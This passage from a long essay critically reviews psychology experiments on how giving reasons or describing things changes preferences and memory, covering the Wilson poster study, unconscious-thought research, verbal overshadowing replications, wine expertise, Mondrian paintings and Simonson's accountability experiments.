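| Reasons, humorous | 6 of 8 | 8.25 | −0.45 |

These satisfaction scores weight all five answers equally, so they don't average to exactly 0.26 and −0.26.

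The second row fits the theory poorly. Fourteen women gave reasons and took an art poster anyway. They split between the Monet and the Van Gogh in almost the same proportion as the controls, and they had rated their poster higher before choosing it. Weeks later they were less satisfied than the controls who took art. If they had been as satisfied as those controls, the gap between the two conditions would have been about 0.18 on this scale instead of 0.42. More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from women who took the same kind of poster as nearly all the controls.

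Perhaps the reasons these women wrote made them like the painting more than they usually would, and they were disappointed when the feeling wore off. But the difference between 14 women and 19 could easily be chance. The two groups also aren't strictly comparable, because the women's own choices determined which group they were in. Wilson and colleagues give the same warning about their comparison.

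Only one woman in the control group took a humorous poster, which causes a different problem. Anyone might tire of a humorous poster after 25 days, whether or not she had given reasons before choosing it. To rule this out, we would compare women who took a humorous poster after giving reasons with women who took one without giving any. The one control who did so had given her poster the top rating of 9, and her satisfaction weeks later was below average. Because one person is too few for a comparison, the experiment leaves open whether the six dissatisfied women had gone back to an earlier evaluation or had merely got bored with a joke.

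Giving reasons would have lowered satisfaction in either case, since it led more women to take the posters that disappointed them. The small cells don't affect the comparison between the full groups, which rests on random assignment, but they leave it uncertain why satisfaction fell. During the call, the experimenter asked each woman only about the poster she owned. If the experimenter had asked for new ratings of all five, the researchers could have seen whether women in the reasons condition had returned to preferring the art. Assigning the posters at random, after only some of the women had written reasons, would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of living with a particular picture.

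### Later poster studies

The 1993 experiment does not appear to have a published direct replication. The closest successor is *On the benefits of thinking unconsciously* (2006), in which Dijksterhuis and van Olden also had people choose one of five posters to take home. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren, in *A Theory of Unconscious Thought* (2006), describe this study as a replication and extension of the earlier one, but no group had to write down reasons. All three groups looked at the posters briefly. One group then chose right away, another thought about the posters for nine minutes before choosing, and the third spent nine minutes on an unrelated task before choosing.

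When the researchers telephoned a few weeks later, the distracted group were happier with their posters than either of the other groups. They also wanted about twice the price that the people who had deliberated asked for to sell their posters. Dijksterhuis and Nordgren conclude that people keep weighing their options unconsciously while they attend to something else, and that they weigh them better this way.

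Straight after choosing, the deliberators showed the largest gap of the three groups between their rating of the chosen poster and their average rating of the other four. But how much they liked the chosen poster then did not predict their later satisfaction, whereas in the other two groups it did. Wilson and colleagues similarly found that people were keen on a poster when they chose it but that the keenness didn't last.

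According to Brain Blogger's *When To Think Less About Your Choices* (2014), a popular summary of the 2006 experiment, people who chose at once were no more satisfied than those who deliberated. If Wilson's control group resembles the people who chose at once, the 2006 experiment failed to reproduce the harm found in 1993, because nine minutes of thought left people no less satisfied than no thought. But Wilson's controls spent several minutes writing about something else before they chose, which makes them a little like the distracted group. If they are compared with that group instead, the 2006 result agrees with the 1993 one, but the 1993 gap might then come partly from a benefit of distraction and not only from harm done by giving reasons.

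In *Unexpected benefits of deciding by mind wandering*, Giblin, Morewedge and Norton (2013) report a larger poster experiment with 133 students. Some had to think carefully until they identified the poster they most preferred, others let their minds wander until a poster came to mind, and the rest received one at random. Deliberators and mind-wanderers liked their posters about equally, averaging 5.69 and 5.67 on a 7-point scale, although the two groups tended to choose different posters. Students who received a random poster averaged 4.01. When the researchers offered to buy the posters with real money, deliberators and mind-wanderers required about the same amount to sell.

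So people can choose differently without being less satisfied. But Giblin and colleagues used five posters that were about equally popular in a pretest, so switching from one to another was unlikely to make anyone much less satisfied. They also measured satisfaction within the same session, before any earlier evaluation had time to return. And as they point out, an instruction to think carefully is milder than one to list reasons. Their result is evidence against the idea that deliberation in general spoils a choice, which is a broader claim than Wilson and colleagues made.

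### Distraction against deliberation

Most researchers testing whether distraction helps people choose have used imaginary cars or apartments instead of posters. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested the idea with 399 students, under the conditions its supporters considered most favourable. Every student made one choice after deliberating and one after a three-minute word puzzle. The best of the four options had nine good features out of twelve, and the worst had three. Students picked the best option 58.2% of the time after deliberating and 61.9% after the puzzle, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.6% and 55.2%. These first-choice results were almost eight times more probable if distraction had no effect than if it had the effect suggested by six earlier positive experiments.

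They also combined 61 results, including their own, in a meta-analysis. Forty-five showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and four favoured deliberation. On average, distraction had a small advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the studies that found a significant advantage were small and imprecise, which suggests that small studies with the opposite result had gone unpublished. After a standard correction that fills in the results presumed missing, the average fell to 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.14.

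This undermines the theory that Dijksterhuis and Nordgren built on the poster result, but it bears only indirectly on the 1993 experiment, because none of these studies compared people who wrote reasons with people who didn't. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also left satisfaction out of the meta-analysis. They found eight comparisons of satisfaction after deliberation and after distraction, but analysed only choices among options with many listed attributes, where researchers can define a best answer.

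If anything, the meta-analysis slightly supports Wilson and colleagues' interpretation. If a few minutes of distraction don't improve choices, their control group probably didn't gain much from writing about college majors, and the lower satisfaction in the reasons condition is more likely to have been caused by giving reasons. In the large experiment, students who could take as long as they liked deliberated for only 23 seconds on average. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people make up their minds while reading about the options and then look for support. Writing down what is good and bad about every option may change an opinion that a few minutes of free thought would not.

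Their criticism of small studies does apply to the poster experiment. They argue that comparing separate groups of people who each make a single choice easily produces false positives, because a few unusual people in one group can create a difference. Wilson and colleagues compared groups of 21 and 22 women, and each woman chose once. First reports from small samples also tend to exaggerate an effect, since a smaller difference would not have reached significance. If the true effect on satisfaction is half the size Wilson's team found, a replication would need about 120 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

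## How long the change lasts and whom it affects

Wilson and colleagues propose that people return to their usual attitude some time after giving reasons. If so, a rating taken right after people give reasons should poorly predict what they do months later. Timothy Wilson had tested this in 1984, with a different team, on dating couples.

### Dating couples

In *Effects of Analyzing Reasons on Attitude-Behavior Consistency*, Wilson, Dunn and colleagues (1984) asked people in steady relationships to rate how well the relationship was going. Some of them first analysed why it was going that way. Their ratings correlated much more weakly with whether the couple was still together months later than the ratings of a control group that hadn't done the analysis.

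A correlation with a yes-or-no outcome depends on the difference between two averages:

r = ((M₁ − M₀)/s) × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average rating from people whose relationship lasted, M₀ is the average from people whose relationship ended, s is the standard deviation of all the ratings, and p is the share of relationships that lasted. If half the relationships lasted and M₁ were one standard deviation higher than M₀, the correlation would be 0.5.

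Suppose Anna would normally rate her relationship 8 and Beth would rate hers 5. Anna writes that her boyfriend lives two hours away, and gives a 6. Beth writes that hers is funny and gets on with her friends, and gives a 7. If Beth's relationship ends and Anna's lasts, their usual ratings would have predicted this better than their new ones. But if both women had lowered their ratings by two points, Anna's would still be higher and the ratings would predict just as well. So the weaker correlation suggests that reasons analysis affected people differently.

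It also suggests that people didn't act much on their new attitudes. If Anna had left her boyfriend because of the distance, her lower rating would have been a better forecast than her usual one.

The correlation alone can't show whether people changed their minds or only gave more erratic ratings, as they did with the cartoon faces. Comparing two correlations also takes a lot of data. Researchers would need roughly 130 couples per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.2.

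In another study of students in dating relationships, *Why Do I Love Thee?* (Wilson and Kraft, 1993), some students who analysed their reasons became more positive about the relationship and others became more negative, as in the example of Anna and Beth. An average over the whole group could therefore hide much of the change.

### Analysing reasons more than once

Wilson and Kraft also had people analyse their reasons on four occasions. Wilson and colleagues report that this changed attitudes about as much as doing it once. They mention this because a longer, deeper analysis might have avoided the harm, but four short sessions apparently didn't.

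We can put this more exactly. Let a be a person's current attitude and r the attitude that her reasons imply, and suppose each session closes a fraction λ of the gap:

new a = a + λ(r − a)

If λ is 0.3 and the effects last, one session closes 30% of the gap and four close 76%, so repetition should matter a good deal. If λ is close to 1, the first session closes nearly all of the gap and the other three add little. But repetition would also add little if λ were small and her attitude returned to its starting point between sessions.

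If a person's attitude doesn't drift back between sessions, she feels differently about her partner all month, rather than only for a while after each session. To tell which happens, researchers would need ratings from between sessions, ideally from people who weren't thinking about their reasons at the time.

Preferences may also return only partway to where they started. Lee and Holyoak (2024) studied how, while people are still deciding, their rating of the option they will choose rises and their rating of the other falls. The gap between the ratings shrank soon after the choice but settled at an intermediate level. The study examined ordinary deliberation rather than reasons analysis, but it shows that part of a shift in preference can be temporary while the rest remains.

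### Why the rating predicts one thing and not another

In the poster experiment, a woman's ratings correlated 0.60 on average with which poster she took a few minutes later, and the correlation did not differ significantly between the reasons and control conditions. Wilson and colleagues expected this, because the women chose before their usual attitudes had time to return.

With only 43 women, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Some of them may also have wanted to be consistent and so taken the poster they had just rated highest.

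The length of the wait may matter less than whether people encounter the thing again. In another of the 1984 experiments, people rated how interesting they found some puzzles and then had a chance to play with them. When people had analyzed their reasons first, their ratings were worse at predicting how long they played with each puzzle, even though little time had passed. People soon find out whether a puzzle is fun by playing with it. The women choosing a poster learned little about it by taking a rolled-up copy from a bin, whereas people in a relationship get new evidence about the relationship almost every day.

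Another possible explanation comes from the grant that funded the poster study. According to its abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, analysing reasons makes people's thoughts about a thing more prominent and widens the gap between those thoughts and their feelings. People then report an attitude that reflects their thoughts, while their behaviour still depends more on their feelings. If that is right, a rating can fail to predict even behaviour that follows immediately.

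It also implies that analysing reasons should do no harm when the behaviour depends on thinking. Millar and Tesser (1986) tested this, again with puzzles. They had some people attend to how each puzzle made them feel and others to why they felt that way. Some then played just for fun, while others expected a test that the puzzles would help them prepare for. Ratings made after attending to feelings better predicted which puzzles people played with for fun, while ratings made after thinking about reasons better predicted which ones they chose to practise.

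This affects how we should read the 1984 dating experiment, which didn't separate people who stay with a partner mostly because they enjoy the relationship from people who weigh practical matters. A list of reasons will probably describe the first group poorly. But if someone is deciding whether to share a lease for another year, a rating that reflects her reasons might predict her decision quite well.

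### People who know more about what they are judging

Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989) found that people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons for them, while people who knew a lot did not. Wilson and colleagues attribute the difference to the reasons each group gave. Less knowledgeable people tended to give reasons both for and against, some of which conflicted with their earlier attitude. Knowledgeable people's reasons were mostly consistent with their earlier attitude.

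According to this explanation, people who analyse their reasons base an attitude on a small sample of their beliefs. Suppose someone can think of only three reasons, drawn at random from everything she believes about a candidate. If 90% of her beliefs are favourable, at least two of the three reasons will be unfavourable about 3% of the time. If 60% are favourable, the figure rises to about 35%. People probably don't draw their reasons at random, since some are easier to put into words, so the risk for someone with mixed beliefs could be even higher.

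Consistent beliefs, then, protect people from this change, and knowledge helps only so far as it makes beliefs consistent. That would explain why dating partners are vulnerable, since they know a great deal about each other but much of it is mixed. A loyal party supporter whose beliefs all agree will hardly change, even if most of those beliefs are false, so a lack of change doesn't mean the original attitude was sound.

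According to Wilson and colleagues, change is also more likely when a person's initial feelings conflict with her beliefs, and when a contrary reason happens to be on her mind. Seligman, Fazio and Zanna (1980) had shown the effect of contrary reasons with dating couples. Partners whom they led to think about the outside rewards of dating each other said they were less in love. This is useful evidence because the researchers influenced which reasons came to mind, unlike in the poster experiment.

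The poster experiment is a weaker test of whether knowledge matters. The researchers had records of art courses for 35 of the women and split this group at the median number of courses taken.

| Art courses | Condition | Rating of art posters | Rating of humorous posters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Control | 7.39 | 3.63 | 3.76 |
| Fewer | Reasons | 5.56 | 6.08 | −0.52 |
| More | Control | 6.25 | 4.17 | 2.08 |
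| More | Reasons | 6.50 | 4.97 | 1.53 |

Among women who gave reasons, those with less training showed no preference for the art, while those with more training preferred it almost as strongly as the controls did. But each of the four groups had only about nine women, and the test of whether training altered the effect of reasons was not significant (p = .10). Training made no detectable difference to which posters the women took. Art students may also differ from other students in ways unrelated to knowledge. In the control condition, they liked the Monet and the Van Gogh less than other women did, so there was less of a preference to disrupt.

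The women's satisfaction weeks later followed a similar pattern. Among those with less training, controls averaged 0.21 and women who gave reasons averaged −0.54. Among those with more training, the averages were 0.14 and −0.02. Here too, the direct test of whether training mattered was not significant (p = .14). Wilson and colleagues then compared the women with less training who gave reasons against the other three groups combined, and the difference was significant (p < .01).

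But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. It gives a weight of −3 to one group and +1 to each of the others, which is exactly what we get by adding three comparisons:

- controls minus women who gave reasons
- women with more training minus women with less
- the drop in satisfaction among women with less training minus the drop among women with more

Using the averages above, these come to 0.91, 0.45 and 0.59, for a total of 1.95. Only the last, which is 30% of the total, is relevant to whether training protects people. So the comparison could have been significant even if giving reasons had affected both kinds of women equally.

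The researchers also measured how consistent each woman's reasons were by dividing the larger of her two counts, for and against, by the total. A woman who gave four reasons for and one against would score 0.8. On the art posters, women with more training averaged 0.80 and the others 0.65, while on the humorous posters the two groups were nearly equal at 0.71 and 0.73. The theory predicts this pattern, because training in art shouldn't make anyone an expert on humorous posters. However, the pattern narrowly missed significance (p = .08), and the analysis included only 18 women. The poster results agree with the political ones but would be weak evidence on their own.

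### Stating preferences before and after reflection

Consumer researchers have reasons to expect the opposite of what Wilson found. People who think hard about a product often form lasting attitudes, because they connect the product with more of what they know. Sengupta and Fitzsimons raised the conflict in a 2000 paper on brand preferences, subtitled "Disruption or Reinforcement". They tried to reconcile the opposing predictions in *The Effect of Analyzing Reasons on the Stability of Brand Attitudes* (2004). Delay is central to the dispute because people can give the same immediate rating whether their attitude will soon fade or last.

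Hauser, Dong and Ding tested something similar with expensive purchases and waited at least a week before checking. In *Self-Reflection and Articulated Consumer Preferences* (2014), they argue that people learn what they want by making realistic decisions. UNSW BusinessThink's *Are your customers revealing their true preferences?* retells their example of Maria, who wanted to replace her old Ford with a sporty coupe that had a sunroof and wasn't black, white or silver. After reading about the available cars, she preferred a second-hand BMW or Audi, and later bought an Audi.

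The car experiment had 204 American participants, who stood a chance of winning a car that matched their answers. Ver Donck, Vander Stichele and Huys (2020) describe its three tasks in *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field*. In one, participants looked through 30 realistic car profiles and said which they would consider buying. In another, a structured exercise called Casemap, they picked the best and worst version of each feature. In the third, they wrote an email telling a friend what to look for when buying a car for them. Participants did the tasks in different orders, and a week later they all judged 30 more profiles.

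The researchers used the relative Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory, to score how well each person's statements predicted these later judgements. The score depends on how close the predicted probabilities come to what people chose. A simple count of correct predictions would have been misleading, because if someone would consider only six of the 30 cars, guessing "no" every time would be right for 80% of them without revealing anything about her taste.

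Emails that people wrote before doing the profiles or Casemap predicted their later judgements less accurately than emails written afterwards. Hauser and colleagues also found signs that writing too early interfered with people's ability to state their preferences, even after they had a chance to reflect.

The experiment contradicts Wilson only in part. It shows that careful thought can help people describe what they want, but it helped when people made decisions and compared listed features. The task closest to reasons analysis was the email, where people had to find the words themselves, and they did it badly when it came first. The experiment also had no control condition in Wilson's sense, since everyone wrote an email at some point.

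The researchers also tried to predict something different. The car profiles were lists of features, and a week later people judged more such lists. From Millar and Tesser's results, we would expect thinking to help with this task. Nobody had driven the cars in the meantime, whereas someone who has a Monet on the wall or is in a relationship learns how they feel from experience. Features that sounded important may then turn out not to matter.

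Early mistakes seem to last, which is the hardest result to reconcile with Wilson's account. UNSW BusinessThink reports that in a later study of mobile phones in Hong Kong, people tended to keep their first thoughts, and some of the errors in them went uncorrected. Songting Dong suggests that the cause may be memory or a determination to stick to a decision. The women judging posters believed nobody would read what they wrote, so they had less reason to be stubborn than the car buyers, who were giving instructions to someone else. The car buyers may also have had no earlier evaluation to return to, because few people have a settled opinion about a car with dozens of possible features, whereas most have a habitual way of looking at pictures.

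An experimenter could test this by having everyone write the email first, then letting half of them drive the cars during the week while the other half see only more lists of features. If direct experience undoes the effect of giving reasons, the drivers should move away from what they wrote and the others should stay close to it.

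## Faces, wines and paintings described in words

In the experiments described so far, people explained why they liked something or expected a team to win. Psychologists have also asked people to describe something they had seen or tasted, then tested whether they could recognise it. A recognition test has right answers, so these experiments avoid the argument about whose taste should count.

### The bank robber

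Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. In their first experiment, participants spent 20 minutes on an unrelated task, then half of them wrote a description of the robber while the others listed American states and capitals. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up of eight photographs. Those who had described him were 25 percentage points less likely to identify him. In their fourth experiment, people wrote the description straight after the video and waited ten minutes before the line-up, and the difference was 22 points.

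The samples were small, and the 95% interval for the fourth experiment ran from about 1 to 44 points. In 2014, 31 laboratories in ten countries repeated the study using a protocol that Schooler helped to write (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014, *Registered Replication Report*). Participants watched the original 44-second video and spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and their capitals. They also did a crossword for 20 minutes.

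The organisers had meant to copy the first experiment but mistakenly put the crossword after the description instead of before it. One of the teams noticed, and before anyone had analysed the data, the organisers decided to run a second round in the intended order. Of the laboratories, 22 took part in that round.

| Order of tasks after the video | Original difference | Difference in replication | 95% interval | Laboratories |
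|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description, crossword, line-up | −22 points | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 | 31 |
| Crossword, description, line-up | −25 points | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 | 22 |

In both rounds, results varied between laboratories about as much as they would by chance. No single laboratory in the first round found a statistically significant effect, so anyone counting significant results would have concluded that there was no effect. But a laboratory would need roughly 2,400 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference, and the protocol asked for at least 50.

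Moving the crossword changed two waiting times. In the first round, people described a fresh memory and then waited before the line-up. In the second, they described a memory that was 20 minutes old and went straight to the line-up. The harm may wear off during the wait, or describing an older memory may do more damage. As Alogna and colleagues point out, the timing matters to the police, because witnesses often describe a suspect some time after the crime but seldom immediately before a line-up.

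Some earlier work suggests that the harm does wear off. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) reviews experiments in which a delay between the description and the test restored people's performance, as did listening to music or solving a maze. The original memory also seems to survive. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino cite another of the 1990 experiments, in which describing a face did less harm when people had to recognise it quickly. The proposed explanation was that people recall the face before their description of it, so a time limit leaves less opportunity for the words to interfere.

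### Worse memory or more caution

A witness can fail to pick the robber because she no longer remembers him well, or because she has become reluctant to pick anyone. Participants could answer that the robber was not in the line-up, so either could explain the result.

Among people in the replication who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were less likely than the control group to pick someone else and more likely to say he wasn't there. The share who picked a wrong face was 11.5 percentage points lower in the first round and 15.5 points lower in the second.

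Suppose that 50 out of 100 controls pick the robber, 30 pick a wrong face and 20 say he isn't there. If describers differed from controls as they did in the first round, about 46 out of 100 would pick the robber and 26 a wrong face. Both figures are four lower, as we would expect if describing him only made people more cautious. With the second round's differences, about 34 would pick the robber, but about 30 would still pick a wrong face. Caution alone should have reduced the wrong picks too, so people's memory probably did get worse in this round. The starting figures are invented, but others in a plausible range lead to similar results.

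That evidence is still indirect, because the robber was in every line-up. If describing him makes people cautious, they should do better when he is absent, since declining to choose is then correct. Clare and Lewandowsky found this in 2004. They also found no harm from describing a face when people had to choose someone. But Chin and Schooler cite two studies in which describing a face did harm recognition under that condition. They also cite Brown and Lloyd-Jones, who measured accuracy and caution separately and found a loss of accuracy. Caution therefore seems to explain part of the effect, and perhaps most of it when people describe the face straight away.

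### Wine drinkers with and without a vocabulary

The students who tasted jam may have had too few words for what they liked about it. Melcher and Schooler (1996) tested a similar idea about memory in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*. They expected that describing a wine would impair a person's memory of it when she could taste more than she could put into words.

The study included 107 adults. The 39 novices drank red wine less than once a month. The 43 intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training. The 25 experts drank it about ten times a month and were wine professionals or had taken several wine seminars. On a short quiz about wine, the three groups averaged 1.1, 1.9 and 3.8, so the intermediates had drinking habits similar to the experts' but knew little more than the novices about how to talk about wine.

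Each person tasted a red wine for a minute, then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines, including the original, and rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each was the wine they had tasted first. Their score was their rating for the original wine minus their average rating for the other three.

Only the intermediates did worse after describing the wine. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, though with 43 people it could plausibly have been as small as 0.1 or as large as 1.4. Describing the wine made almost no difference to experts. Novices did slightly better after describing it, but that could be chance. When everyone repeated the task with a second set of wines, describing them no longer made intermediates do worse. Melcher and Schooler suggest that people had learned to switch between what they tasted and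 what they had written.

Among people who did the crossword, scores correlated 0.40 with how often they drank red wine, while among those who described the wine, scores correlated 0.39 with quiz results instead. Melcher and Schooler conclude that describing a wine makes people rely more on verbal knowledge and less on their palate. But when they separated the two kinds of expertise statistically, quiz results correlated 0.30 with scores among describers and 0.17 among the others. With about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

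Researchers can't randomly assign people to be wine experts, so the three groups may have differed in other ways. To avoid this problem, Melcher and Schooler later trained people to recognise mushrooms. According to Chin and Schooler, describing a mushroom hurt the memory of people trained to perceive differences between mushrooms, and helped people who had learned concepts for classifying them.

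The wine result is less secure. Angus Hughson and Robert Boakes tried to reproduce it with 20 novices and 20 regular drinkers who weren't experts, and The Psychologist reports that their study suggested describing wines may help people tell them apart. Vocabulary also may not be what protects experts. In *Language does not explain the wine-specific memory advantage of wine experts* (2016), 24 experts remembered wines better than 24 novices did and were better at naming smells, but the experts who named smells well did not remember them any better. Experts may have better memories for wine, which a few minutes of writing can't easily disrupt.

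### Two paintings by Mondrian

In the poster experiment, each woman wrote whatever reasons came to mind. Ayumi Yamada instead controlled which kind of reasons 129 students gave in a 2009 experiment with two paintings by Piet Mondrian. *Woods near Oele* shows recognisable trees, while *New York City* is abstract.

In one experiment, students looked at two paintings, one representational and one abstract. About half also gave reasons, either for liking both paintings or for disliking both. Jarrett (2009), in *Talking about art can alter our appreciation of it*, reports that students who gave reasons for liking the paintings then tended to prefer the representational one, while those who gave reasons for disliking them tended to prefer the abstract one. Norman (2012), in *Putting Your Intuitive Feelings into Words Can Change Your Preferences*, adds that students found it easier to think of reasons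 for liking or disliking the representational painting.

Jarrett says every student chose a favourite, but Norman says those who wrote about their dislikes chose the painting they disliked more. With only two paintings, listing bad points counted against the woods in either version.

This result fits the idea that attributes gain weight when they are easy to put into words. Suppose a student values the good points of *Woods near Oele* at 6, of which 4 are easy to put into words, and its bad points at 3, of which 2 are easy. She values the good points of the abstract painting, *New York City*, at 5, of which 1 is easy, and its bad points at 2, of which 0.5 is easy. Each painting is worth 3 to her overall, so she has no preference. If listing good points makes the easy ones count 50% more, *Woods near Oele* rises to 5 and *New York City* to 3.5. If she lists bad points instead, and the easy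 ones count 50% more, *Woods near Oele* falls to 2 and *New York City* to 2.75. The value of *Woods near Oele* changes more in both cases because more of its good and bad points are easy to put into words.

It also rules out some simpler explanations of the poster result. If people came to like whatever they had studied closely or found easy to discuss, the woods should have gained in both groups.

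Yamada's own explanation, as Jarrett reports it, puts more emphasis on how easily reasons come to mind. A student who quickly finds something nice to say about a painting may infer that she must like it, without changing how much she cares about any feature. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by asking students for either two good points or ten. Ten are hard to find, so a student who goes by ease should like the painting less after listing ten than after listing two, whereas one who gives extra weight to whatever she lists should like it more.

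We can't be sure that the trees made the difference, because the experiment used only one painting of each kind and the paintings also differ in other ways, such as colour and mood. There is also no right answer to which Mondrian someone should like, so the experiment is better evidence that giving reasons changes preferences than that it makes them worse.

McGlone, Kobrynowicz and Alexander (2005) found some support in a wider range of art. In *A certain Je Ne Sais Quoi*, novices and experts rated works whose features were either easy or difficult to put into words. Giving reasons changed the novices' ratings but not the experts'. It also affected how people rated a second work, for which they had given no reasons.

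### Explanations for faces and explanations for preferences

Researchers have three main explanations for why describing a face makes people worse at recognising it. Chin and Schooler think different explanations probably apply in different situations.

One explanation, called recoding, is that a witness who writes that the robber had a thin nose later looks for a thin nose instead of the face she saw. If she was wrong about the nose, her description misleads her. This would explain why Meissner, Brigham and Kelley, in *The influence of retrieval processes in verbal overshadowing*, found the greatest harm when people had to fill 25 lines, even if that meant guessing. But many studies found that people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. And in one experiment, people who described a car became worse at recognising a face they had also seen, even though nothing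 they wrote about the car could have misinformed them about the face.

That result is easier to explain if describing things shifts people from taking in a face as a whole to examining its parts. Macrae and Lewis produced a similar effect without asking for any description. They showed people large letters made of small ones. People who had to report the small letters were then worse than controls at picking out the robber, while people who reported the large letters were better. But when Chin and Schooler reviewed the field, few researchers had directly measured whether describing something causes such a shift.

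The third idea is the one tested with the line-ups, that describing a face makes people more cautious about choosing.

Caution cannot explain why preferences change. Suppose giving reasons makes a person more critical and lowers her evaluation of everything by the same amount c. Then

(U(A) − c) − (U(B) − c) = U(A) − U(B),

and she still prefers whichever option she preferred before. In the poster experiment, moreover, ratings of the art fell while ratings of the humorous posters rose.

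Recoding could have affected the jam students, who had to remember how five jams tasted while they wrote. It is a less plausible explanation for the poster results, because the women could see the posters and didn't need to rely on a description.

A shift from the whole to its parts comes closest to the changed-weights account. We can add a term for overall impression, h, to the weighted sum:

U = w_0 h + Σ w_k x_k

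Looking at parts lowers w_0 relative to the other weights, which would make people like a Monet less if most of its appeal comes from the overall effect. This shift alone should change preferences in the same direction whether people list good points or bad ones. But the preferences of Yamada's students moved in opposite directions, so the particular reasons they found must have mattered too.

The effect that McGlone and colleagues found on a second artwork resembles the finding that describing a car impaired memory for a face, but it is weaker evidence for a general shift in how people think. Someone who has just decided that colour matters will apply that to the next painting as well. To rule this out, an experimenter could use two things that share no relevant features, for example by asking people to explain their taste in jam and then having them rate posters. If their preferences among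 the posters changed, the cause would be a more general change in their thinking.

### Why the face replication doesn't cover preferences

Chin and Schooler list the jam study as an example of verbal overshadowing, alongside studies of faces and wines. The 31 laboratories did not test the jam study's finding, so their results don't confirm it. Their participants described a man's appearance without saying whether they liked anything, and the laboratories counted correct identifications.

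Memory and preference can also change independently. A woman who has talked herself into preferring a cat poster may still recognize the Monet among a hundred similar paintings. Someone else may forget most of what a film looked like and still prefer it to every other film she has seen. So the jam result would hold even if the laboratories had found no effect on memory for faces.

The replication makes it more believable that putting an experience into words can interfere with a judgement that doesn't normally depend on words. But we can't use the 16-point figure to estimate how much giving reasons changes preferences, particularly if caution accounts for some of it.

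This research is more useful as a guide to designing a replication of the jam study. Moving a crossword to a different point in the procedure reduced the effect on faces by three-quarters, so a team that tested only the weaker order might have concluded that there was no effect. In the jam study, students rated the jams soon after writing their reasons. A new experiment could have some students rate them at that point and others after a 20-minute puzzle, with control groups that wait equally long. If the ratings recovered during the puzzle, the change would have lasted only minutes. The poster experiment could not detect such a quick recovery because its follow-up telephone calls came weeks later.

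## Products chosen by people who must justify the choice to others

In the jam and poster studies, people wrote down reasons that they believed nobody would read. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, instead made students accountable to others for their choices without asking for written reasons. The students chose among beers, cars and other products described on paper. His experiments help to separate two influences that annotation work often combines, writing down reasons and being accountable to others.

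### A third beer

Simonson's main experiment had 372 students from marketing courses at three American universities. He told a randomly chosen group that their choices would stay confidential and that they shouldn't write their names. He told the rest that a booklet would list everyone's choices by last name, that the class would evaluate the choices, and that they might have to justify their decisions. This second group printed their names and initialled each page of choices. Nobody in either group wrote down any reasons.

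In one problem, a six-pack of beer cost $1.90 and had a quality rating of 65, while another cost $2.80 and had a rating of 75. Some students saw only these two. A second group also saw a $3.10 beer with a rating of 75. The $2.80 beer dominates this one, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The $1.90 beer doesn't, because its quality is lower. A third group also saw a $2.20 beer with a rating of 65 instead of the $3.10 beer, and only the $1.90 beer dominates it.

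Hardly anyone wants the third beer, and adding it doesn't change the price or quality of the other two, so their weighted-sum utilities, U(A) and U(B), stay the same. Yet the share of people who choose an option tends to rise when experimenters add another option it dominates, meaning one that is worse in some respect and better in none. Researchers call this the attraction effect.

| Beer | Condition | Share with two beers | Share when it dominates the third | Share when the other beer dominates the third |
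|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.90 | Confidential | 36% | 42% | 26% |
| $1.90 | Accountable | 27% | 44% | 11% |
| $2.80 | Confidential | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| $2.80 | Accountable | 73% | 87% | 53% |

Adding the $3.10 beer raised the share of the $2.80 beer by three points when the choice was confidential and by 14 when students expected to justify it. Simonson ran the same test with two cars, one with a smoother ride and the other with better fuel economy. Across the two beers and two cars, an option that dominated a third gained an average of about 9 points among students whose choices were confidential and about 20 among those who expected to justify theirs, although one of the cars gained slightly more in the confidential condition.

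Each percentage comes from only about 62 students, so we shouldn't read much into any single figure. Simonson's combined analysis is better evidence. It uses a formula similar to Bradley-Terry, which gives an option an extra 1.17 points if it dominates another, and a further 0.44 points (standard error 0.19) if the student is accountable. If two options are otherwise equal, and we leave aside the dominated one, the 1.17 points give the dominating option a 76% share. Accountability raises this to 83%, with a plausible range of about 78% to 88%.

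Simonson's explanation is that the students didn't know whether their classmates cared more about price or quality. If a student defends a beer by saying that quality matters more, the class may disagree. But nobody can dispute that $2.80 is a better price than $3.10 for beer of the same quality, so that is a safe reason to give.

The accountable students also seem to have guessed what the class would admire. When the $2.80 beer dominated the third, they chose it 20 percentage points more often than students whose choices were confidential. When the cheap beer dominated the third, the difference was two points. The audience may have made quality matter more to them, as well as making dominance a more useful argument.

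The pressure was fairly mild. When asked how much they expected to have to justify their choices, accountable students averaged 4.20 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.19 for the others. People who were certain they would be questioned might react more strongly. The accountable students also had their names on the page, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prospect of justifying their choices mattered or whether it was enough that classmates would know what they had chosen.

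### The middle option

Simonson also predicted a compromise effect, in which an option gains share when it becomes the middle one. When students chose between an apartment 11 miles away with a condition rating of 90 and one 6 miles away with a rating of 75, half chose the nearer one. When Simonson also described a third apartment, 1 mile away with a rating of 60, the share choosing the 6-mile apartment rose to 66%. The third apartment was unavailable, so it couldn't take share from either of the others.

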